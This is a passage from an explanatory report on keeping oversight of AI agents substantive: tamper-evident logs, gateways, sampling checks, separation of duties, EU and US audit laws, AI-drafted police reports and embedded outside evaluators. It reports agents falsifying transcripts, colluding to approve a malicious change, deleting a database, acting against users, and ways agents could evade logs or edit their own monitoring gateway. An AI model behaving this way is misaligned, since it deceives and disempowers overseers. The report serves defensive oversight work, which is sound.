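The company Surety has kept a chain of this kind since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). To hide a change to an old entry, someone would have to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper. Readers learn nothing about the documents, because nobody can work back from the hash to the text.

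Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, applies a related method to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. It arranges the hashes in a tree, so an outsider needs only about 30 of them to confirm that a log of a billion entries contains a particular one. But a log will also accept a certificate that an issuer gave to an impostor. The website's owner finds out only if she, or someone working for her, checks the log and sees a certificate she never requested.

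### What a perfect chain leaves open

Haber and Stornetta write in a later abstract, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, that a valid time stamp verifies that the document existed in its current form at the stated time. If the agent logs "Checked against last year's orders" without having checked, the chain will preserve that false sentence unchanged. In the earlier example, the record revealed 6 of 20 bad actions. Adding hashes would make it harder to remove any of those 6 later, but it would not reveal the other 14.

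A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, although it does reveal when an entry has been deleted. If the agent had made a fourth payment through a channel that the software didn't cover, the log would still end in 38 and the accountant would find nothing wrong.

A hash chain also doesn't show why the agent acted. The trail may include the agent's reasoning text, but this is a self-report, and a hash can show only that the text existed by a certain time. This is still useful, because the agent can't change its stated reasons to fit an outcome once the operator has given someone else a hash of them.

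### Who writes the entry

How an entry gets into the log therefore matters more than how securely the operator seals it. Suppose the shop tells its agent to call a logging tool after every action. The agent could skip the call, describe the action wrongly or stop after an error, and a hash chain would seal whatever it wrote. The shop could instead send every command through a gateway, a separate program that records the command before passing it on. If the gateway stores its records where the agent's account can't write, the agent doesn't control what the entries contain. Even without hashes, the gateway's log would usually be better evidence than a perfectly sealed log written by the agent.

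This depends on the gateway being the only route and being out of the agents' reach. The falsified transcripts from the Hugging Face attack showed that a file that looks like a raw log may contain entries an agent made up. Where agents write most of the code, one of them may also maintain the gateway. A shop that wants to rely on its gateway would be wise to keep the program small and have people check every change to it.

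Evidence from outside the operator's systems is even harder for an agent to influence, but each source covers only a narrow set of facts. The bank's statement shows that 400 left the account and on what day. A network record from equipment the agent can't control shows which addresses its machine contacted and how much data it sent, but usually not what the data was, since most traffic is encrypted. Counting the lamps in the warehouse may expose a false stock figure but won't explain it.

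Such evidence helps only if somebody compares it with the agent's records and is willing to believe it when the two disagree. The Post Office was not willing to believe its cash counts over its computer records. The evidence must also be kept where the agent cannot alter or delete it, unlike the database in the Replit case.

Overseers therefore don't have to depend on what the system writes about payments, network connections and goods, and in these areas the first premise holds only for operators who haven't arranged anything better. The premise is much stronger for judgements, such as whether a repair counts as equipment or which tests a change needs. A raw log can show which files the agent opened before it decided, but someone still has to know whether those were the right ones.

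### The cost of keeping and reading it all

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that there are no mature tools yet for monitoring as many agents as are now in use. In one example, a bank uses agents to sign up new clients. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange with other agents, storing and processing the data becomes impractically expensive. The data is also spread across several companies that don't share it.

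For a smaller operator, storing the text may be the easy part. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 agents a day and each produces a transcript of a million tokens, at about four bytes per token:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 4 bytes = 4 gigabytes a day, or about 1.5 terabytes a year

That fits on one ordinary hard disk, though images and copies of files would take up more space. But at the pace assumed earlier for the Hugging Face transcripts, a person would need about 25 years of full-time work to read one day's output.

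Srikumar and Nguyen advise operators to monitor high-stakes agents more closely than one that summarises meetings, and to log at a sensible level of detail. They note that network engineers often record only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in a thousand. But sampling makes more sense for reading logs than for recording them. If the shop logged one refund in a thousand, it would almost certainly have no entry for a particular fraudulent one, so no later search could find it. A complete log that nobody has read can still be searched later, as Anthropic's transcripts were.

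Automated checks can also be made to need much less computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing power used by its classifiers, which look for policy violations in its models' output, from 23% to about 1%. It did this by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the light check flagged.

Complete logs also put other people's privacy at risk, because an agent's transcripts can contain customers' addresses, complaints and bank details. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a shared format for agents' records, with privacy protections built in from the start. The records would cover which model an operator called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. A shared format would help most where a job passes through several companies' systems and an investigator has to combine their records.

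Formal standards are further along for AI systems in general. ISO, the international standards organisation, says its ISO/IEC 24970 standard sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. In June 2026 it had reached the final stages of production. Smith (2026) reported that month in *Two standards, one architecture* that a European companion, EN 18229-1, had only just gone out for comment. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the European draft covers how to implement logging, how to identify the events worth recording and what the organisation using a system needs to monitor. Its drafters intend it to support compliance with the AI Act.

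### What the AI Act requires operators to keep

The AI Act requires human oversight under Article 14 and also requires record-keeping, both only for high-risk systems. Some record-keeping duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and others on the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date | See Article 18 |
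| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation available to authorities | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | 6 months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | 6 months |

Under the EU AI Act, logs of high-risk systems must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, though other laws may require longer. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a software guide for operators, gives ten years for these logs, but that period applies to the documentation.

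By the seventh month, an operator could therefore have polished technical documentation but no raw logs to check it against. If an AI system drafted the documentation, the law would have preserved the system's account of itself but not the logs, which are better evidence. Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, whose records went unread for 8 to 16 weeks, but not for an error that surfaces at the end of a financial year.

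Article 12 leaves much of the detail open. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must record, among other things, the period of each use and who verified the result. It doesn't require tamper-evident logs or a logging component separate from the AI system. A standard could fill these gaps, and a cautious provider might do so without one.

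None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to apply them to most high-risk systems from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

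### Police reports without a first draft

American police forces have already had to deal with a gap in the audit trail. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells Draft One, software that turns the camera's audio into a draft police report. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that she has reviewed it, and submits it or copies it into the force's own records system.

In July 2025 EFF, a digital-rights group that campaigns against AI-written police reports, published an investigation of Axon's Draft One based on public records and the company's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Once the officer closed the window, nobody could tell which sentences the AI had written.

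Axon had said much the same. One of its product managers told a roundtable that the company didn't store the original "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Most operators who keep poor records are probably careless or short of money. But a complete trail can also be used against whoever keeps it, and Axon presented the lack of one as a benefit.

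Axon's logs for Draft One recorded who had requested a draft and who had signed for it, so EFF's conclusion that there was "no meaningful way to audit" the product is slightly overstated. But the logs were awkward to use, and the police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000, but only because it required a disclosure sentence that it could search for. Axon, meanwhile, was tracking internally which reports had used the product.

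Investigators may also have the camera footage as independent evidence of what people said. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test on an old Australian case in which Draft One wrote that a person had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were no threats. The footage was enough to expose the error, but if the sentence had reached a signed report, the footage could not have shown whether the AI or the officer had put it there. A court may need to know that to judge whether the officer is a reliable witness.

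California responded with SB 524, a law in force since January 2026. Under *Penal Code section 13663*, police must disclose in a report that it was written with AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The police must keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the report, along with an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage the AI used.

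A defence lawyer who compares the first draft with the final report can see what changed, but not every step in between. An earlier version of the bill from the California Legislature (2025) would have required the program to keep all changes and identify who made them. The final law dropped this requirement.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a setting, added since EFF's finding, that retains the AI's unedited draft, so the finding no longer holds for every police force that uses the product. The setting is off by default, and the product still doesn't save the edited versions. Another setting deletes the draft when the force deletes the footage, which would break the Californian rule if the report were kept longer than the footage. The guide tells forces in that position not to use this second setting.

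Officers can dictate or type extra details for the AI to work into the draft, and can even generate a draft without any footage. The audit trail records that an officer added details, but Axon doesn't store what she said or typed. A sentence in the retained "AI-generated" draft may therefore come from the recording, the officer's account or the AI's invention. The trail can't show which if the recording and the officer's memory don't settle it.

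Axon offers safeguards to make officers read the draft, but they produce weak evidence that anyone checked it. A force can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. Removing them shows that she looked through the text, but she could find them without playing the recording. A force can also require her to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%, but moving words around counts as a change.

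In November 2026 a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a man suspected of drunk driving because he couldn't tell how much of the arrest report an AI tool had written. That report came from a different product, Truleo, and said that everything in it rested on the officer's account, but the court didn't have the original account. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that in a second case, which involved Draft One, the commissioner gave the report limited weight for a similar reason. He also rejected the most serious charge in that case, for the separate reason that the report didn't describe enough of a threat. The police force concerned knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised the issue of AI use in reports.

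The county's prosecutors have suggested that officers add a statement that AI helped only with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that every fact came from the officer. The statement would be another self-report, this time by a person, and a court would have no good way to check it without the first draft.

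## Institutional arrangements that keep oversight substantive

An officer who certifies that AI only tidied the grammar in her report is vouching for her own work. Accountants try not to rely on that kind of assurance, so they separate duties. Whoever authorises or carries out a transaction must not also keep or check its record. Firms that follow this rule usually split the work into four jobs: authorising a transaction, holding the money or goods, recording the transaction, and reconciling the record with outside evidence such as a bank statement.

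### Why accountants divide the work

Suppose a customer owes a shop 400 and pays in cash. A clerk who takes the money and also keeps the customer accounts can pocket the 400 and write off the debt as uncollectable. The books balance, and the customer has no reason to complain. If a colleague keeps the accounts, the clerk can pocket the cash, but the customer will still appear to owe 400. When the colleague sends her a reminder, she produces her receipt, which exposes the theft. Dividing the work also exposes honest errors, because two people who record the same payment separately rarely make the same mistake.

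The rule costs staff and time. A shop with one bookkeeper can't follow it fully, so the owner may open the bank statements herself.

Collusion defeats separation of duties. If the clerk and the colleague agree to share the 400, the colleague writes off the debt and the two sets of records match. But separation of duties still means a thief needs a partner, and anyone the thief asks might refuse or report the attempt.

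Now suppose the shop gives the four jobs to four copies of one model, each with its own account and permissions. A repair bill arrives, and the first copy approves it as a purchase of equipment. The second pays it, the third books it as equipment, and the fourth finds the payment on the bank statement and signs off the month's accounts. The copies misread the bill in the same way without colluding, so the shop's several approvals all rest on one judgement.

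Extra approvals from copies of the same model add little if the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Agents can also collude, as when some of them approved another agent's malicious change during the attack on Hugging Face.

Separate permissions are still worth having. If an agent can record payments but not release them, another agent has to act before its mistake costs money. But at least one job should go to a person, an ordinary program or a different model. Reconciliation is a good candidate because the bank supplies the evidence, a simple program can match most lines, and a person can look into the rest. Reconciliation won't catch the repair bill, though, since the payment really was made. To catch that, somebody other than the model has to authorise purchases or check a sample of its classifications.

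### How many random checks are enough

A random check can find faults that nobody suspected, and the number needed follows from a short calculation. If a share p of records is faulty, a record picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, the chance of finding none must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

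Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

At a fault rate of 1%, that is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, so 299 checks. At 0.1% it is 2,995. (For low rates, 3 ÷ p is close enough.)

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, as long as the sample is a small part of that total. A company whose agents submit 480,000 changes a day needs the same 299 checks as the shop with 480, so sampling becomes more attractive as output grows. At 20 minutes a check, the shop's five reviewers would need about five working days for 299 checks and about fifty for 2,995.

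If all 299 records are sound, the fault rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce that result at most one time in twenty. The rate could easily be 0.1%, since at that rate 299 checks would find no faults about 74% of the time.

The formula holds only if a check always recognises a fault. If checks recognise only a share d of faults, p × d replaces p. At a 1% fault rate, a checker who spots 80% of faults needs 373 checks. One who only rereads the agent's self-reports needs many more. The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 27% of bad actions from the record, would need 1,109. If no faults showed in the self-reports, no number of checks would be enough. She might still stop at 299 and report, with apparent statistical backing, that fewer than 1% of changes were faulty.

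Each check must therefore use independent evidence, such as by rerunning the program, asking the supplier or counting the lamps. Someone other than the agent should also choose the sample, and only after the agent has finished the work.

The main objection to random checks is that they are nearly useless against rare disasters, such as the six break-ins during Anthropic's tests. Operators need targeted searches to find those.

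### Limiting output to what people can review

An operator can also limit the amount of work to what its reviewers have time to check. The shop's reviewers have time for 60 full reviews a day. Under a strict limit, the software would block the sixty-first change until the next day. The shop would lose seven eighths of its agents' output, which few owners would accept.

A looser limit would apply only to changes that could do serious harm. Suppose 48 of the 480 daily changes affect payments, customers' data or the agents' own permissions. After fully reviewing those, the reviewers would have time each day to check 12 of the other 432 at random. Over 25 working days they would make 300 random checks, enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty change if 1% of the ordinary changes were faulty. The limit would take effect only if more than 60 changes a day could do serious harm, though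 the shop could set a lower threshold to protect time for random checks.

Someone has to sort the changes, and the agent's description is a poor basis for doing so. A program that checks which files the agent altered would be better, though it would probably still have classed the Norwegian fix as ordinary. A limit on the number of changes encourages engineers to combine several into one, so the limit works better if the operator sets it in lines of code or estimated reading time.

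The evidence for this design is thin. Neither the patterns Carlucci and colleagues modelled nor the figures from the software company that doubled its output show that people given more time per change would read more carefully. A company that limits its output may also lose business to competitors that don't, so a limit is easiest to keep if it covers only the changes the company most wants to get right.

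### Judging the work before reading the explanation

A cheaper design alters only the order in which a reviewer sees a code change and the agent's description of it. The review software hides the description until she has recorded what the change does, which parts of the program it affects and whether she would accept it. She can revise her verdict after reading the description.

This makes her less likely to adopt the agent's view, and it leaves a record that the agent didn't write. The operator can also see how often the description changed her mind, and later whether she was right to change it.

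Delaying the agent's description can withhold information a reviewer needs. An agent that writes "I could not check this for leap years" tells her where to look, and without the original task she may not even know what the change is for. The software should therefore show her the task from the start and delay only the agent's description. A tired reviewer can still type "looks fine" to make the description appear.

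The direct support for this design in code review is also only a modelled pattern, but an operator could test the design fairly easily by planting one fault in each of 200 changes and hiding the description for a random half. If reviewers caught 45 of the 100 faults with the description hidden and 30 with it visible, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

### Records that people write, and tests of what they understand

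An operator can have people, not agents, write a few important records, such as the reasons for releasing a system, the cause of a serious incident or the case for an exception to the rules. To write such a record, a person must first work out what happened. The work may take her hours, and her document may well be less complete than an agent's. She could also paste in an agent's draft, so her name on the record is weak evidence that she understands it.

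*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but AI can now produce a coherent one that nobody understands.

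They propose that whoever makes the decision should write a Personal Understanding Statement, which claims that she understands enough to make it. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why she is choosing between these options and not others. For each, she has to demonstrate five abilities. Adapted to the shop, the questions might look like this:

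| Ability | Question for the engineer who approves the Norwegian fix |
|---|---|
| Reason | What evidence supports the claim that no other country is affected? |
| Explain | How would she describe the change to a colleague in her own words? |
| Predict | What will the site show for a midnight order when the clocks go back? |
| Challenge | What could make the agent's claim false? |
| Revise | What would have to change before Swedish orders could use the fix? |

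Nobody can understand every part of a complex system, so the decision-maker's statement separates what she understands herself from what she takes on trust, with her reasons for trusting it. She also lists what she doesn't understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. If it does, she has to learn what she's missing, justify relying on someone who understands it, or not make the decision.

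The tests include defending the safety case without automated help and responding to AI output that is plausible but logically flawed. Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be a particularly important ability to demonstrate. It is also among the easiest to mark, at least for software, because someone can run the program and compare the result with the prediction.

To test the method, a team of four, supported by two others, spent 12 weeks role-playing a decision at a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They found they couldn't justify the deployment as first proposed, so they limited it to one team, added controls, and changed the decision to whether to invest in further controls and evidence. In writing the statements, team members also had to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the analysis themselves.

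The trial shows that people can follow the method and that it can change a decision. Because the team devised the tests but never took them, the trial didn't establish whether the tests distinguish people who understand from people who don't. The method's developer also supported the trial.

Barrett and colleagues leave open how far trust can extend. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. If the engineers rely on documentation that an agent wrote, everyone above them unknowingly relies on the agent's self-report.

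### Full figures for an auditor, summaries for the public

A description of an organisation's controls can be accurate when written and misleading a year later. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want regulators to ask for operating figures as well. Their examples include the share of agents' activity that is monitored, the time between an alert and an intervention, the volume of agents' changes compared with reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to the agents' restrictions. At the shop, such figures would have shown the time per change falling from 20 minutes to 2.5.

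Some of these figures would help an attacker by showing which activity nobody monitors. Carlucci and colleagues suggest giving the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted firm, and publishing only summaries or redacted versions.

The auditor needs the full list of exceptions as well as their published average age. Suppose a company has 40 exceptions in force. Thirty-nine are 10 days old, and one, which lets an agent write to the server that stores its own logs, is 700 days old. The average age is about 27 days, which suggests a well-run company, and only someone with the full list would find the 700-day exception.

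Collecting the figures should be easy, since most already exist in review and monitoring software. But a company can improve a figure without improving its oversight, for example by cancelling an old exception and granting it again the same afternoon, or by closing alerts quickly without investigating them. The auditor needs the underlying entries to notice this, and if agents maintain the software that calculates the figures, she has another reason to recalculate some herself. Carlucci and colleagues say that current AI regulation doesn't generally require this kind of disclosure, so there is little experience to show whether it works.

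### Outsiders and the raw logs

An outside auditor's independence removes one reason to overlook a problem. But if she reads only the company's documents, she has no more evidence than a reviewer who reads only the agent's description.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. METR says the researchers would need complete transcripts or environments in which to reconstruct the incident, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR's Frontier Risk Report had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

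METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI was a narrower one, and it found that the first selection of transcripts was far from complete. This is good evidence that outsiders need to check whether they have the whole record.

Outside access has real costs for a company. Transcripts can contain trade secrets, customers' data and details that would help an attacker, and visitors take up the time of staff who know the systems. Companies therefore have legitimate reasons to restrict access, but the same restrictions can also hide embarrassing evidence. As of mid-October 2026, existing laws and promises differed greatly in what they let outsiders see:

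| Arrangement | Status | Outside check | Access to raw logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | None required | None |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by January 2028 | Optional | No right of access |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with registration compulsory from January 2029 | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | No right, but auditors must report gaps in their access |
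| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Compulsory every year | Only if "reasonably necessary" for the audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Encouraged | No stated right |
| Anthropic's pledge | Voluntary, in progress | Six evaluators from METR | Probably for internal agents, not customers' |
| OpenAI's pledge | Voluntary, contracts not final | Embedded assessors | Not yet settled publicly |

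### What state law requires

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess the risks of using their models internally, and they may not make materially false statements about any of this. The developers write all these documents themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's similar law requires an independent audit.

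In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors. One of them, SB 813, is much more modest than the "landmark law" its author, Jerry McNerney, called it in a press release from his office. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and funding. But the law expressly doesn't require any company to hire one or undergo an audit, and it gives the organisations no right of access to anything. A company might still want an audit because courts can treat it as relevant, though not conclusive, if somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system.

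The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may audit the controls that AI systems need to comply with state law. Auditors may not examine a system or control that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client, which is a form of separation of duties. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who worked on its subject for the client in the previous 12 months.

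The rule against judging one's own work applies to people and firms. The law doesn't mention the AI an auditor uses, so an auditor could apparently have a developer's model read the logs of that developer's agents. The investigators at OpenAI did much the same and reported the problems it caused.

AB 1405 gives auditors no right to raw logs, but it requires them to list any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access they had. An auditor who saw only the company's documents would have to say so if that left a material gap. However, the law requires her to give the report to the company she audited, which already knows what it withheld. The public may never see the list unless another law or a contract requires publication.

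Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each developer must hire an independent auditor to check every year whether it complies with the law and its own published framework.

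Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary". These include unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act, but the Act doesn't mention raw logs. An auditor could argue that she needs them because the framework must cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight. She can hardly tell whether the developer monitors its agents as promised without seeing what the monitors recorded. A developer could reply that its internal summaries are enough. The audit provisions don't settle this. They require the developer to keep the audit report for years, but not the underlying logs.

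A developer may also forbid the auditor from copying or removing material, restrict her notes and make her work on its premises. These are reasonable precautions against leaks. But an auditor with millions of transcripts to review needs software to search them, and under these rules she would probably have to use the developer's computers and perhaps its models.

The audit report must describe what kind of information the auditor reviewed. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. If the description survives redaction, readers will learn whether the auditor saw logs or only documents. That could put some pressure on developers, probably more than the threat of a fine does. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), while every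 company covered has revenue above $500 million.

The audits might not begin as planned. Wilson Sonsini considers the Illinois law more exposed to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws because it requires audits. Congress could also require them. The "Great American AI Act", still a discussion draft in July 2026, would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors (DLA Piper, 2026).

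### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 President Trump presented a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording doesn't entitle the auditor to see any particular record, and a company that ignored it wouldn't be breaking the law.

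Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to embed outside evaluators in the company, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR had begun. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models.

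These terms don't mention raw logs. Anthropic's risk teams presumably use transcripts of the company's internal agents, so METR can probably see those too. Transcripts of agents that customers run would count as customer data.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This right is valuable because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative when assessing the company's AI research.

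Other evaluators get less information. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that banks have teams of resident examiners, and says six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. The volume of flagged transcripts partly supports him. Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 a week. If the six did nothing but read transcripts for 40 hours a week, at 20 minutes each, they would read 720, or less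 than 1%.

But a random sample of 720 transcripts would be enough to estimate how often common faults occur. If none of them contained a particular fault, the team could be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.4% of the flagged transcripts did, provided that reviewers could recognise it in 20 minutes. Six people can therefore check whether the company's account of its ordinary operations is roughly right, though they would need searches and tips from staff to find a rare disaster.

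Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another problem. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The Illinois law will bar auditors from auditing a developer if either has a financial interest in the other, but its definitions don't specify whether a joint business group counts.

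OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed embedded evaluators as well, but the company had made less progress by mid-October. It said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had also fired three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

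The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. Employees can tell evaluators which logs to open, which may be the quickest way to find the relevant one among millions of transcripts. The accounts of the dismissals conflict, but one of the two former employees says his old colleagues are now afraid to speak.
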